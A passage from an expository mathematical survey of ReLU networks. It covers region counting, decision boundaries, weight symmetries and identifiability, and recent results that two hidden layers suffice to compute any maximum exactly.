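where an entry "not x" counts as 1 − x. At a corner of the cube of zeros and ones, this penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

The penalties alone are not enough, because inputs between the corners can avoid them all. At (½, ½), each of the four possible clauses with two variables has a sum of 1 and thus no penalty, although no choice of true and false satisfies all four. (The paper's own example has only three of these clauses, and x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 satisfies them.) The construction therefore adds a function T that is 0 at the corners and negative everywhere else. With ε = 1/(n + 1), the network computes

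max(0, T(x) + ε − the sum of the penalties).

Away from the corners, T is at most −ε, so the output is 0. Near a corner that violates a clause, the penalty is at least ε, so the output is again 0. At a corner that satisfies the formula, the output is ε. For the formula above, the only such corner is (0, 1). So the network has more than one region exactly when the formula has a solution.

Even approximating the number of regions is NP-hard in general. A similar construction with n inputs and three hidden layers gives one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions if it has one. With 20 inputs, an approximation that could distinguish 1 region from at least 1,048,577 would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution. Whether a good, efficient approximation exists for one hidden layer is an open problem.

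### Decision boundaries

A classifier with one output typically assigns an input to one class if the output is positive and to the other if it is negative. If the network is F − G, the boundary between the classes is the set where F = G. If the classifier has two outputs, F₁ − G₁ and F₂ − G₂, and chooses the larger, they are equal where

F₁ + G₂ = F₂ + G₁.

Both sides are max-affine, so this is the same situation with F = F₁ + G₂ and G = F₂ + G₁.

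At a boundary point, the largest term of F and the largest term of G have the same value, which is also the value of max(F, G). If these two terms are different affine functions, they tie for the maximum, so the point lies where max(F, G) changes from one term to another. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, state this as a theorem for networks with one hidden layer and two outputs.

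The theorem needs an exception for outputs that are equal on a full-dimensional set. If the outputs are ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), then max(F, G) = max(0, x, y). Both outputs are zero when x and y are negative, but 0 is the only largest term of max(F, G) there, so the largest term does not change within that region.

The set where max(F, G) changes term can also be larger than the boundary. Suppose a classifier compares the tent with a threshold c, so that F = max(0, x, 2x − 2) and G = max(0, 2x − 2) + c. For c = 0.5,

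max(F, G) = max(0.5, x, 2x − 1.5),

which changes term at 0.5 and 1.5. These are exactly the points where the tent has height 0.5. For c = −1 there is no boundary, because the tent is never negative, but max(F, G) equals F and still changes term at 0 and 2. To find only the boundary, one has to record which list each term came from and keep the points where a term of F ties with a term of G.

Alfarra and colleagues work with the polytope of slopes. Two affine terms are equal on a hyperplane perpendicular to the difference of their slope vectors. In a network without biases, the polytope for max(F, G) is the convex hull of two zonotopes, and its edges are perpendicular to the possible pieces of the boundary. A small change to the polytope should therefore change the boundary's directions only slightly.

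They tested this by removing the smallest weights from a network with two inputs and 40 hidden units, then training it again. The edges kept their directions when training restarted from the original initial weights, but with new initial weights the directions changed considerably and accuracy fell. They also designed a pruning method that tries to preserve the polytope. It removed 90% of the parameters from the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 with a marginal loss of accuracy. They also perturbed the polytope to find small changes to an input that make the network misclassify it.

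A list of regions gives the decision boundary more directly, because the network is one affine function on each region and the boundary there is the part of a hyperplane that lies inside the region. Wei and colleagues use this to draw the boundary of a six-layer network at several stages of training on the two half-moons. According to Lezeau and colleagues, Piwek and co-authors used tropical geometry in 2023 to count the pieces of a boundary exactly.

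### Components that are not piecewise linear

All these methods need regions with flat walls and a single affine function on each region. Convolutions, pooling, residual connections and batch normalisation with fixed statistics meet these conditions. Wei and colleagues applied their program to convolutional classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that also contained average pooling and batch normalisation, but they varied only two input coordinates at a time.

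Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain several components that are not piecewise affine. Many use the activation GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU's graph is curved, so no finite list of affine functions reproduces it exactly. Replacing GELU with ReLU changes the activation's output by at most about 0.17, but later layers can magnify this error.

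Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It computes both afresh for every input, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed statistics. A small constant prevents division by zero. Without it, doubling the vector would leave the result unchanged. A continuous function with this property must be constant, because repeatedly halving the input moves it towards the origin without changing the value. Layer normalisation is not constant, so it would be discontinuous without the small constant. Adding the constant makes it continuous but curved.

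Softmax attention compares a query vector q with key vectors k₁, …, k_N through the scores sᵢ = q·kᵢ. It then averages N value vectors with weights proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), where τ > 0 is called the temperature. The connection with maxima comes from the inequality

max sᵢ ≤ τ·log Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) ≤ max sᵢ + τ·log N.

As τ approaches 0, the middle expression becomes the maximum of the scores, and attention selects the value vector with the highest score. A tropical analysis of attention can use this limit, but the limit alone does not make a transformer piecewise linear.

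Real transformers do not run at temperature zero, so the limit is a good approximation only where one score is well above the others. With τ = 1 and 1,000 keys, the best score may have to exceed the others by about 11.5 before its value vector receives 99% of the weight.

Another problem is that the keys usually depend on the input as well, so the scores are quadratic. Let the query and one key both equal the input (a, b), and let the other key be (2, 0). The two scores are then a² + b² and 2a, and the key (2, 0) has the higher score inside the disc of radius 1 around (1, 0). No finite number of linear inequalities can describe a disc. If the keys are fixed and only the query varies, the boundaries are flat again.

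Even then, if the values are fixed and different, the selected value jumps from one vector to another at a wall, which a difference of two max-affine functions cannot do because it is continuous. With fixed keys, the maximum of the scores is max-affine in the query, but the output of the attention layer cannot be written as such a difference. An exact tropical description of a whole transformer would therefore require changing its attention, its normalisation and any smooth activations, and it would describe the changed network, not the original.

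## When do different weights give the same function?

Many settings of the weights give the same function. Some differ only in the order or scale of the hidden units, and these have the same terms in F and G, apart from the labels. Others have different F and G but the same F − G. For a fixed architecture, polynomial equations and inequalities describe all the weights that give a particular function. In most architectures, some functions determine their weights up to the order and scale of the hidden units.

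### Rescaling and reordering hidden units

Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), the first change multiplies the unit's output by c, and the second cancels that factor.

In the tent network with letters, unit i contributes vᵢ⁺ℓᵢ to terms of H and vᵢ⁻ℓᵢ to terms of G. Rescaling turns vᵢ⁺ℓᵢ into (vᵢ⁺/c)(cℓᵢ), which is the same affine function, and the same holds for vᵢ⁻ℓᵢ. So every term of F and G stays the same. In a deeper network, the unit's own F and G are multiplied by c, but the positive and negative parts of the next layer's weights that multiply them are divided by c, so the next layer's terms do not change.

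Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their weights and biases, only changes the labels of the terms. In the tent network, each term is labeled by a subset of the hidden units, so swapping units 1 and 2 swaps the labels {1} and {2}, and the lists still contain the same affine functions.

Valluri and Campbell use more general units, which output max(z, τ). Shifting the threshold τ also leaves the function unchanged if we adjust the biases to compensate.

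### The tent has another symmetry

The factor c cannot be negative, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias therefore changes the output by −vz, where v is the unit's output weight. But several such changes can cancel. In the three-unit tent,

t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

reversing all three units changes the output by −x + 2(x − 1) − (x − 2) = 0. So

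t(x) = ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(2 − x)

is the same tent. At x = 1, for example, it gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. No rescaling or reordering leads from one set of weights to the other. The two maxima are also different:

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| original | max(0, x, 2x − 2) | max(0, 2x − 2) |
| reversed | max(0, 2 − x, 2 − 2x) | max(0, 2 − 2x) |

Reversing the units adds 2 − 2x to both F and G, and this cancels in the difference.

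For this architecture, we can find all the weights that give the tent by hand. Let unit i compute ReLU(uᵢx + cᵢ) and have output weight vᵢ, and let b be the output bias. The tent folds at 0, 1 and 2, so each of the three units has to produce one fold. If they do so in this order, then

c₁ = 0, c₂ = −u₂, c₃ = −2u₃, v₁|u₁| = 1, v₂|u₂| = −2, v₃|u₃| = 1, b = 0,

and the u's are either all positive or all negative. With mixed signs, the graph would have a nonzero slope to the left of 0, because no other selection from the numbers 1, −2 and 1 adds up to zero. Two choices of sign and six orders of the units make 12 separate pieces, each with three free scales. So in the ten-dimensional space of weights and biases, the tent corresponds to 12 three-dimensional pieces.

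### All the weights for one function

A semialgebraic set is a set described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The 12 pieces form such a set, since |u| is u or −u depending on the sign of u. Valluri and Campbell prove more generally that, for any architecture and any function f₀ that it computes, the weights, biases and thresholds that give f₀ form a semialgebraic set. Every semialgebraic set has finitely many connected pieces.

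Their proof uses the difference form. Let f = F − G for the unknown weights and f₀ = F₀ − G₀ for the known ones. Then f = f₀ exactly when

F + G₀ = G + F₀.

Both sides are now max-affine. Every max-affine function has only one shortest list of terms, so the two sides are equal exactly when their shortest lists agree. If F and G come from the reversed tent and F₀ and G₀ from the original, both sides have the same four necessary terms, but the terms arise from different sums:

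| Necessary term | As a sum in F + G₀ | As a sum in G + F₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 2x | (2 − 2x) + 0 | (2 − 2x) + 0 |
| 2 − x | (2 − x) + 0 | (2 − 2x) + x |
| x | (2 − x) + (2x − 2) | 0 + x |
| 2x − 2 | 0 + (2x − 2) | 0 + (2x − 2) |

The weights determine which terms are necessary and which of those match, so the proof treats each possibility as a separate case. A case consists of a set K of labels on the left, a set K′ of the same size on the right, and a matching between them. It requires that K and K′ label exactly the necessary terms and that matched terms have the same slope and constant.

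Requiring slopes and constants to be equal gives polynomial equations in the weights. Redundancy is harder to express this way because it is a condition on every input x. For this, the proof uses the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which takes any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities using "for every" or "there is" over the real numbers and turns it into an equivalent one without those phrases. So each case describes a semialgebraic set, and the set of weights that give f₀ is the union of these sets.

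The union is finite because the labels depend only on the architecture. For the three-unit tent, F and G have eight labels each, so each side of the equation has 8 · 8 = 64 labels, whatever the weights. There are more than 10⁹⁴ ways to choose K, K′ and a matching, but the same cases cover all weights.

These conditions are polynomials in w⁺ and w⁻. Valluri and Campbell divide the space of weights by sign pattern to get polynomials in the weights themselves. There are finitely many patterns, so the union of the resulting sets is still semialgebraic.

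### Does the difference form help?

The theorem also has a one-step proof that doesn't use index sets or matchings. The statement "for every x, f(x) = f₀(x)" is a first-order formula over the real numbers, because y = ReLU(z) means "z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0". By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the set of weights that satisfy this formula is semialgebraic.

The longer proof adds a list of conditions, but Valluri and Campbell do not work out this list for any architecture. They believe a modified version of cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an algorithm for eliminating the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", could compute the polynomials.

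The list of cases also needs to be corrected for labels that have the same term. If two labels share a term, we can delete either one as long as the other stays, so by the paper's test neither is necessary. Such duplicates occur in nearly every network. In the tent, v₂⁺ = 0, so every term of F appears at least twice and none would count as necessary. We can fix this by choosing one label for each necessary term. The chosen terms must then all be different, none may be redundant given the others, and no other term may ever exceed their maximum.

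We can also avoid matchings. The two sides are equal exactly when no term on either side exceeds the maximum on the other, which we can check with the weighted-average test for redundant terms. For the three-unit tent, this gives 64 + 64 = 128 conditions instead of 10⁹⁴ cases. However, the weights in the averages are additional unknowns.

Valluri and Campbell also claim that a network with a single layer, and hence no hidden units, is determined by its function. In their notation, if max(ax + b, t) = max(cx + d, s) for every x, then a = c, b = d and t = s. This is true if the slopes are nonzero, because then both terms are necessary. But max(0·x + 1, 3) and max(0·x + 2, 3) both equal 3 for every x, although their biases differ.

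### All the functions of one architecture

In their paper on real tropical geometry, Brandenburg and colleagues treat a difference form as a point whose coordinates are the slopes and constants of its terms. With n terms in F, m terms in G and d inputs, there are (n + m)(d + 1) coordinates. They prove that some semialgebraic subset of this space represents exactly the functions that a given architecture can compute. For L layers, including an output layer with ReLU, they state that polynomials of degree at most L + 1 describe this subset.

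A single unit shows what such conditions look like. With split weights it is

max(W⁺x + b, W⁻x) − W⁻x.

Let the slopes in F be p and q, and let the slope in G be r. The conditions are

q = r, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, and pᵢqᵢ = 0 for every input i,

while the constants that belong to q and r must be zero. (The paper prints q ≤ 0, but both parts of a weight are non-negative.) The equation pᵢqᵢ = 0 is there because a weight cannot have a positive and a negative part at once. It has degree 2, which is L + 1 for one layer. If we leave the weights unsplit, the conditions are simply q = r = 0 and two zero constants, so the subset depends on how we write the difference form.

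For more layers, the relations in the proof also contain the last layer's weights as unknowns. Eliminating these unknowns can raise the degree of the polynomials, and the proof does not show that the degree stays at L + 1. Alexandr and Montúfar restate the theorem with the same bound and say that the structure of the equations and inequalities for a given architecture is still an open problem.

The subset has far fewer dimensions than the space containing it. For example, the tent network with two hidden units and a ReLU output has eight terms in F and four in G, each with a slope and an intercept, for a total of 24 coordinates. Only seven weights and biases determine these coordinates, and rescaling either hidden unit leaves them unchanged, so the subset has at most five dimensions.

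### Hidden symmetries

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden" for every symmetry other than rescaling and reordering. They describe four ways in which continuous families of hidden symmetries arise. The tent's hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) are enough to build an example of each:

| Cause | Example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
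| a unit is never on | ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1) | all its weights and its bias, slightly |
| two units in neighbouring layers are never on together | ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + v₃h₃), with h₃ = ReLU(x − 3) | v₃, to any number up to 1 |
| a later unit wipes out folds from earlier layers | the same network, with v₃ ≤ 1 | the 3 in h₃, to any number from 2 upwards |
| the hidden outputs lie on a line wherever the next unit is on | ReLU((1 − s)h₁ + s·h₂ − 3 + s) | s, to any number from 0 to 1 |

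In the two examples with h₃, the last unit still computes the tent, because it is off for x > 2 and adding h₃ with a weight of at most 1 is not enough to turn it on again. In the example with s, the unit is on only for x > 3, where h₂ = h₁ − 1, so s cancels and the unit computes ReLU(x − 3).

Such changes alter F and G but leave the function F − G the same. Lowering v₃ from 0 to −1, for example, adds h₃ to both F and G. Requiring F = F₀ and G = G₀ would therefore exclude some weights that give the right function. Those weights do satisfy Valluri and Campbell's equation, F + G₀ = G + F₀.

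### Which architectures have identifiable weights?

A setting of the weights is identifiable if rescaling and reordering produce every other setting that gives the same function on the same architecture. The tent's weights are not identifiable, because we can reverse all three units without changing the function.

In 2020, Phuong and Lampert found weights without hidden symmetries for architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before, but they compared them only with other generic weights, which avoid certain exact coincidences. Grigsby and colleagues treated architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights, so small enough changes to these weights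 leave them identifiable. This result covers all architectures of the two earlier kinds that meet the width condition. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not show that most weights are identifiable.

The proof builds on Rolnick and Kording's 2020 method for reconstructing a network from its function. It uses the places where folds cross. Let r₁ = ReLU(x₁) and r₂ = ReLU(x₂), and consider the second-layer unit ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1). Its fold follows x₂ = 1 to the left of the line x₁ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 just to the right, so it bends at (0, 1). The first-layer fold x₁ = 0 stays straight there. So wherever folds from two different layers cross, we can tell which unit is in the earlier layer. If the folds of each pair of units in neighbouring layers cross, and all folds remain visible in the output, we can work out the layers and then the weights.

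Grillo and Montúfar construct networks with these properties one layer at a time:

1. Inside a bounded polytope, the folds of the first layer are nearly parallel and do not meet.
2. Each fold of the next layer crosses all of them.
3. The construction repeats in a smaller polytope on which the layers so far are affine.

Every layer has at least one active unit at each point of the original polytope, so no layer removes the folds created by earlier layers. Small changes to the weights preserve all of these properties.

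The reconstruction alone proves only that no other weights *with the same crossing properties* give the same function. Grillo and Montúfar first show that, for generic weights, the function determines the arrangement of folds, so all generic weights that give the function have the crossing properties too. Genericity also rules out reversals like the tent's, which depend on the exact cancellation 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The non-generic weights form a set of lower dimension, so they cannot give every function that the open set gives. Removing the weights whose functions non-generic weights also give leaves a smaller open set of identifiable weights.

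They argue that the 2023 paper lacks such steps and that its construction does not appear to keep all the necessary folds visible. In their example with layers of width two, the third layer is inactive near a point where earlier folds cross, so the crossing does not show up in the output. The 2023 conclusion still holds for architectures with at least two inputs, because the new theorem covers them.

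The case of layers of width one is still open. Everything after such a layer depends on a single number, so the folds of later units no longer cross in the way the method requires. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable weights, but call this somewhat speculative.

The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the largest number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. It equals the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, so only rescaling reduces it below the total number of weights and biases. With two inputs, three hidden layers of 10 units and one output, there are 230 weights and 31 biases, and the dimension is 261 − 30 = 231.

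### How common are hidden symmetries?

An open set can be tiny. Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random weights reach the maximum functional dimension. For each architecture they drew 5,000 settings of the weights, computed the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and biases at many random inputs, and counted how many of these gradients were linearly independent. The hidden layers were as wide as the input:

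| Width | Share at the maximum, three hidden layers | Share at the maximum, five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

When they kept the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly with width. Adding depth reduced the share in both experiments.

The test can underestimate the dimension because a finite sample of inputs can miss a region. Reaching the maximum rules out only continuous families of hidden symmetries, so there may still be other, isolated weight settings that give the same function. For example, the tent's weights reach the maximum of 10 − 3 = 7, but reversing all three units gives the same function.

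In some architectures, the dimensions clustered in peaks about one layer width apart. A unit that is never on should lower the dimension by twice the width, and two units that are never on together should lower it by 1. Neither explains the spacing, so Grigsby and colleagues suspect the other two causes.

Grillo and Montúfar prove that a network can have hidden symmetries even when no network with fewer units in some of its layers computes the same function. Their theorem applies to architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer including the input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. Every such architecture has an open set of weights with this property and a two-dimensional family of hidden symmetries.

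In their construction, two units of the last hidden layer are always on. Call their outputs p and q. For a small ε, we can replace p by p + εq and adjust the outgoing weights, since

αp + βq = α(p + εq) + (β − αε)q.

More generally, any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can mix p and q. It has four free entries, and rescaling accounts for two of them. The family of these functions therefore has two fewer dimensions than the set of all functions the architecture can compute. Removing a unit reduces the dimension by at least three, so the smaller architectures cannot compute the whole family.

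The same architecture can thus have open sets of identifiable weights and open sets of non-identifiable weights. Nobody knows how much of weight space each kind takes up.

### Limits on what an architecture can compute

The crossing folds also set a minimum depth for networks that compute the same function. If a fold from each layer bends at a fold from the layer before, any such network with generic weights needs at least as many layers as this chain has folds. Grillo and Montúfar conclude that, when the input and hidden layers have width at least two, an open set of weights gives functions that no shallower network of any width computes with generic weights.

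Without genericity, the folds of a function may not determine which layer each one comes from. The function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)) has three folds that meet at (1, 0). For each of the three, there is a network in which that fold comes from the first hidden layer and the other two come from the second.

Another restriction is that a network's outputs at different inputs are not independent, because the same weights produce all of them. Alexandr and Montúfar look for polynomial equations that the outputs satisfy for all weights that produce a given activation pattern at each input. Their smallest example has two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases. Suppose that only one hidden unit is on at two data points. If its outgoing weights are 2 and 3, and its values at the two points are 1 and 4, then the network's outputs are (2, 3) and (8, 12), and

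2 · 12 − 3 · 8 = 0.

This determinant is also zero for any other weights with the same pattern, because both output vectors are multiples of the same pair of outgoing weights.

The same idea works for any number of layers. Suppose that m data points share an activation pattern in a network without biases, and that the hidden layer with the fewest active units has r of them. The output is then Mx for a matrix M of rank at most r, so every (r + 1) × (r + 1) determinant taken from M is zero. For data points in general position with n₀ coordinates, and for n outputs, Alexandr and Montúfar show that all polynomial equations for the outputs follow from

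- n · (m − n₀) linear equations, if m is greater than n₀, and
- C(n, r + 1) · C(min(n₀, m), r + 1) equations of degree r + 1.

For eight data points with five coordinates each, four outputs and r = 2, there are 12 linear equations and 40 cubic ones. If the network has one output and r is at least 1, all the equations are linear.

Data points with different activation patterns satisfy further equations. In a network with one hidden layer, let M₁ and M₂ be the slope matrices for two patterns. Only the units active in exactly one of the patterns contribute to M₁ − M₂, so its rank is at most the number of these units. Alexandr and Montúfar derive conditions from such differences and from placing the matrices side by side, and they conjecture that these are the only conditions for two patterns and one hidden layer.

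Equations alone do not describe the possible outputs exactly, because the inequalities that define the activation patterns exclude some solutions and a sequence of possible outputs can converge to one that no weights produce. A sequence of functions computed by ReLU networks can also converge to a function that no ReLU network computes. For example, as k grows, ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1) approaches 0 at every x ≤ 0 and 1 at every x > 0. This limit jumps at 0, but ReLU networks compute only continuous functions.

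## How deep must a network be to compute a given maximum?

Two sufficiently wide hidden layers can compute any piecewise-linear function exactly, whatever the number of inputs. Mathematicians proved this in October 2026. Until then, the best general constructions needed more layers as the number of inputs grew, and a 2021 conjecture held that this growth was unavoidable. These results concern exact computation, whereas one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as desired.

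### From a maximum to a network

The smallest building block is the identity that Park and Kim's chain also uses,

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

Three units in one hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). One unit computes ReLU(a − b), and the other two pass b on to the next layer, using b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). For n numbers, the first hidden layer compares the numbers in pairs, the next compares the larger numbers from those pairs, and so on, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. Eight numbers need 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons, so 21 units in three hidden layers are enough. For 1,024 numbers, this method uses 3,069 units in 10 hidden layers.

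The numbers in a tournament can be affine functions of an input x, since the first layer's weights and biases can compute them. A tournament can therefore compute any max-affine function, and two tournaments side by side can compute a difference F − G of two such functions. This construction can use more layers than necessary. The tent needs only one hidden layer, but its F has three terms, so the tournament for F takes two.

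### Why the maximum of d + 1 numbers is the test case

The depth of a tournament depends on the number of terms, which can be enormous. Wang and Sun's signed sums of maxima, published in 2005, avoid this. For any piecewise-linear function of d inputs, no maximum in the sum needs more than d + 1 affine functions. For one input, for example,

max(0, x, 2x − 2) = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x − 2) − x,

and for two inputs,

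max(0, x, y, x + y) = max(0, x, y) + max(x, y, x + y) − max(x, y).

The polytopes of these maxima explain the formula for two inputs. The slopes of max(0, x, y, x + y) are the corners of a square. A diagonal cuts the square into two triangles, which belong to max(0, x, y) and max(x, y, x + y). Both triangles contain the diagonal, so we subtract its maximum, max(x, y), once. The same rule holds whenever we cut a polytope in two. Every polytope in d dimensions can be cut into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and a simplex has at most d + 1 corners. If the terms have constants, only the upper side of their convex hull matters, and it also has d dimensions.

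A network can compute all the maxima in such a sum in parallel, so if k hidden layers are enough for the maximum of d + 1 numbers, they are enough for every piecewise-linear function of d inputs. Arora and colleagues used this in 2018 to show that ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers suffice. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that the maximum of n numbers needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers.

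Mukherjee and Basu had proved the conjecture for three numbers in 2017. One hidden layer is not enough because the function max(0, x, y) folds along three rays that start at the origin, and none of them continues past the origin. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit folds along a whole line with the same strength everywhere, so no sum of such units can fold along only half of a line.

### Five numbers, then twelve

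A tournament needs three hidden layers for five numbers. Bakaev, Hertrich and colleagues (2025), in *Better neural network expressivity*, disproved the conjecture with a formula that needs only two:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄),

where

P₁ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)),

P₃ = max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄, max(x₃, x₁) + max(x₃, x₂)),

Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄).

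Exchanging x₁ and x₂ in P₁ gives P₂, and exchanging x₃ and x₄ in P₃ gives P₄. Each Rᵢⱼ is Q with the extra term xᵢ + xⱼ. A network with two hidden layers can compute each of the nine functions. For P₁, the first layer computes max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) and max(x₁, x₄), and the second takes the maximum of max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂) and max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄).

The inputs (5, 1, 4, 3, 2) show how the formula works:

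| Function | Value | Cancels with | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 10 | nothing | |
| P₂ | 7 | R₂₃ | 7 |
| P₃ | 9 | R₁₃ | 9 |
| P₄ | 8 | R₁₄ | 8 |
| Q | 7 | R₂₄ | 7 |

Only P₁ = 10 is left, and half of it is 5, the largest input. The same cancellation happens whenever x₁ is the largest, because then P₁ = 2x₁. The formula treats x₁ to x₄ alike, so it also works when x₂, x₃ or x₄ is the largest. If x₅ is the largest, all nine functions equal 2x₅, so adding five of them and subtracting the other four leaves 2x₅, and half of that is x₅.

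In this formula, x₅ may be the maximum of a longer list. By applying the formula repeatedly, Bakaev and colleagues rewrite the maximum of 3m + 2 numbers as a combination of maxima, each with m entries of the form max(a, b) + max(c, d) and two ordinary entries. One hidden layer computes the m sums, which leaves m + 2 numbers to compare in each maximum. A maximum of 29 numbers is thus reduced to maxima of 11 numbers, and those to maxima of 5. In general, ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough for n ≥ 4 numbers.

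In 2026, a computer search went further. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) reached ten numbers with two hidden layers in its July version and twelve in a September revision. It looks for a combination of functions of the form

max(a sum of k pair maxima, another sum of k pair maxima),

where a pair maximum is max(xᵢ, xⱼ) and i may equal j. Two hidden layers compute each of these candidates, so the only unknowns are their coefficients in the combination.

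Symmetry makes the problem finite. The order of the inputs does not affect their maximum, so we can average each candidate over all orders and then check only sorted inputs, x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. For sorted inputs, every pair maximum is simply the input with the higher index. The candidates then break up into terms such as

max(x₃ + x₅, 2x₄) = 2x₄ + ReLU(x₃ + x₅ − 2x₄).

Sorting does not determine which of x₃ + x₅ and 2x₄ is larger, so the ReLU remains. The coefficients must make all these ReLU terms cancel and leave xₙ. Each requirement is a linear equation with whole-number coefficients, so a computer can solve the system exactly, using fractions.

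| Numbers | Pairs in each sum, k | Averaged candidates | ReLU terms to cancel | Candidates in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 131 | 15 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 4,716 | 1,428 | 69 |
| 10 | 4 | 216,428 | 47,157 | 402 |
| 12 | 5 | 12,337,637 | 1,504,932 | 16,536 |

A candidate with k pairs in each sum has a polytope of dimension at most 2k + 1. The polytope of max(x₁, …, xₙ) is a simplex of dimension n − 1, which no combination of lower-dimensional polytopes can produce, so k must satisfy 2k + 1 ≥ n − 1. For five to twelve numbers, the search always succeeded with the smallest such k, and a separate program checks the solutions in exact arithmetic. The available computing power was not enough for thirteen numbers.

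The solution for twelve numbers also improves the general bound. To find the maximum of 72 numbers, we can divide them into 12 blocks of six and apply the formula to the block maxima. The first layer then compares pairs of block maxima, and each comparison is a maximum of 12 of the original numbers. Replacing each comparison with another copy of the 12-number network adds one hidden layer. This gives ⌈log₆(n/2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers for n ≥ 3 numbers.

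| Hidden layers | Tournament, 2018 | Bakaev and colleagues, 2025 | Computer search, September 2026 | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 numbers | 5 | 12 | any number |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 | any number |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 | any number |

*Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, August 2026) reports a similar, independent search that found different formulas for the maximum of five to eight numbers. These formulas keep terms like max(x₃ + x₅, 2x₄) whole instead of splitting off a linear part. The formula for eight numbers uses sums of four pair maxima, while the one from the other search uses sums of only three. Wang and Basu could not solve the system for nine numbers exactly in the computing time they had.

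People can check the formula for six numbers without a computer. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, places the numbers at the corners of a hexagon and writes 12 times their maximum as

2 · (the sum of the six maxima along the edges) + 39 absolute values, each with a plus or minus sign.

Each absolute value contains a combination of maxima of two numbers, where the two numbers sit at corners of the hexagon joined by an edge or a short diagonal. Because the hexagon is symmetric, one can assume that the largest number is at a particular corner, and the terms then cancel in small groups. A computer found the formula, but the proof is a hand calculation.

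### Two hidden layers are always enough

The search paper ended with the conjecture that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* proved it in two ways in October 2026. Its authors list proofs by Zimmermann and by Tallavarjula and Rastegar as concurrent work. Both use similar constructions, and *Two hidden layers suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) presents its construction as a simplification of theirs.

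Cutting polytopes is again the main idea. The maximum of four numbers, whose polytope is a tetrahedron, is a small example. A triangular prism can be cut into a tetrahedron and a pyramid with a four-sided base, which share a triangle. In terms of maxima, this means

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) + max(0, x₄ − x₁) + max(x₂, x₃, x₄) − max(x₄, max(x₂, x₃) + max(0, x₄ − x₁)).

The first two terms on the right give the prism, the third gives the shared triangle, and the last gives the pyramid. For the inputs (1, 4, 2, 3), the right side is 4 + 2 + 4 − 6 = 4. The maximum of four numbers is therefore a combination of one pyramid term and maxima of at most three numbers.

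Pyramids are useful because they need only two hidden layers in any dimension. The base is a parallelepiped, which is a sum of segments, so the first layer can compute the maximum of two affine functions for each segment. The second layer takes the maximum of the sum of these results and the affine function for the apex.

The more explicit of the two proofs handles n numbers by enlarging the simplex by a factor of n, shifting its centre to the origin and cutting it wherever a coordinate is zero. When n = 3, this cuts a large triangle into three small triangles and three parallelograms. In general, the parts with n − 1 positive coordinates are copies of the original simplex. Every other part is a sum of simplices with fewer corners, so its maximum is a sum of maxima of fewer than n numbers.

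A collection of pyramids with plus and minus signs then covers all the parts. For n = 3, these pyramids cover each small triangle −2 times and each parallelogram once. The counts for the three triangles add up to −6, so −6 · max(x₁, x₂, x₃) equals a signed sum of pyramids plus maxima of at most two numbers. For n numbers, the factor is n! or −n!. We can divide by this factor to write the maximum of n numbers in terms of pyramids and maxima of fewer numbers, then repeat the argument to remove those maxima too. The AI system Claude Code turned this proof into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

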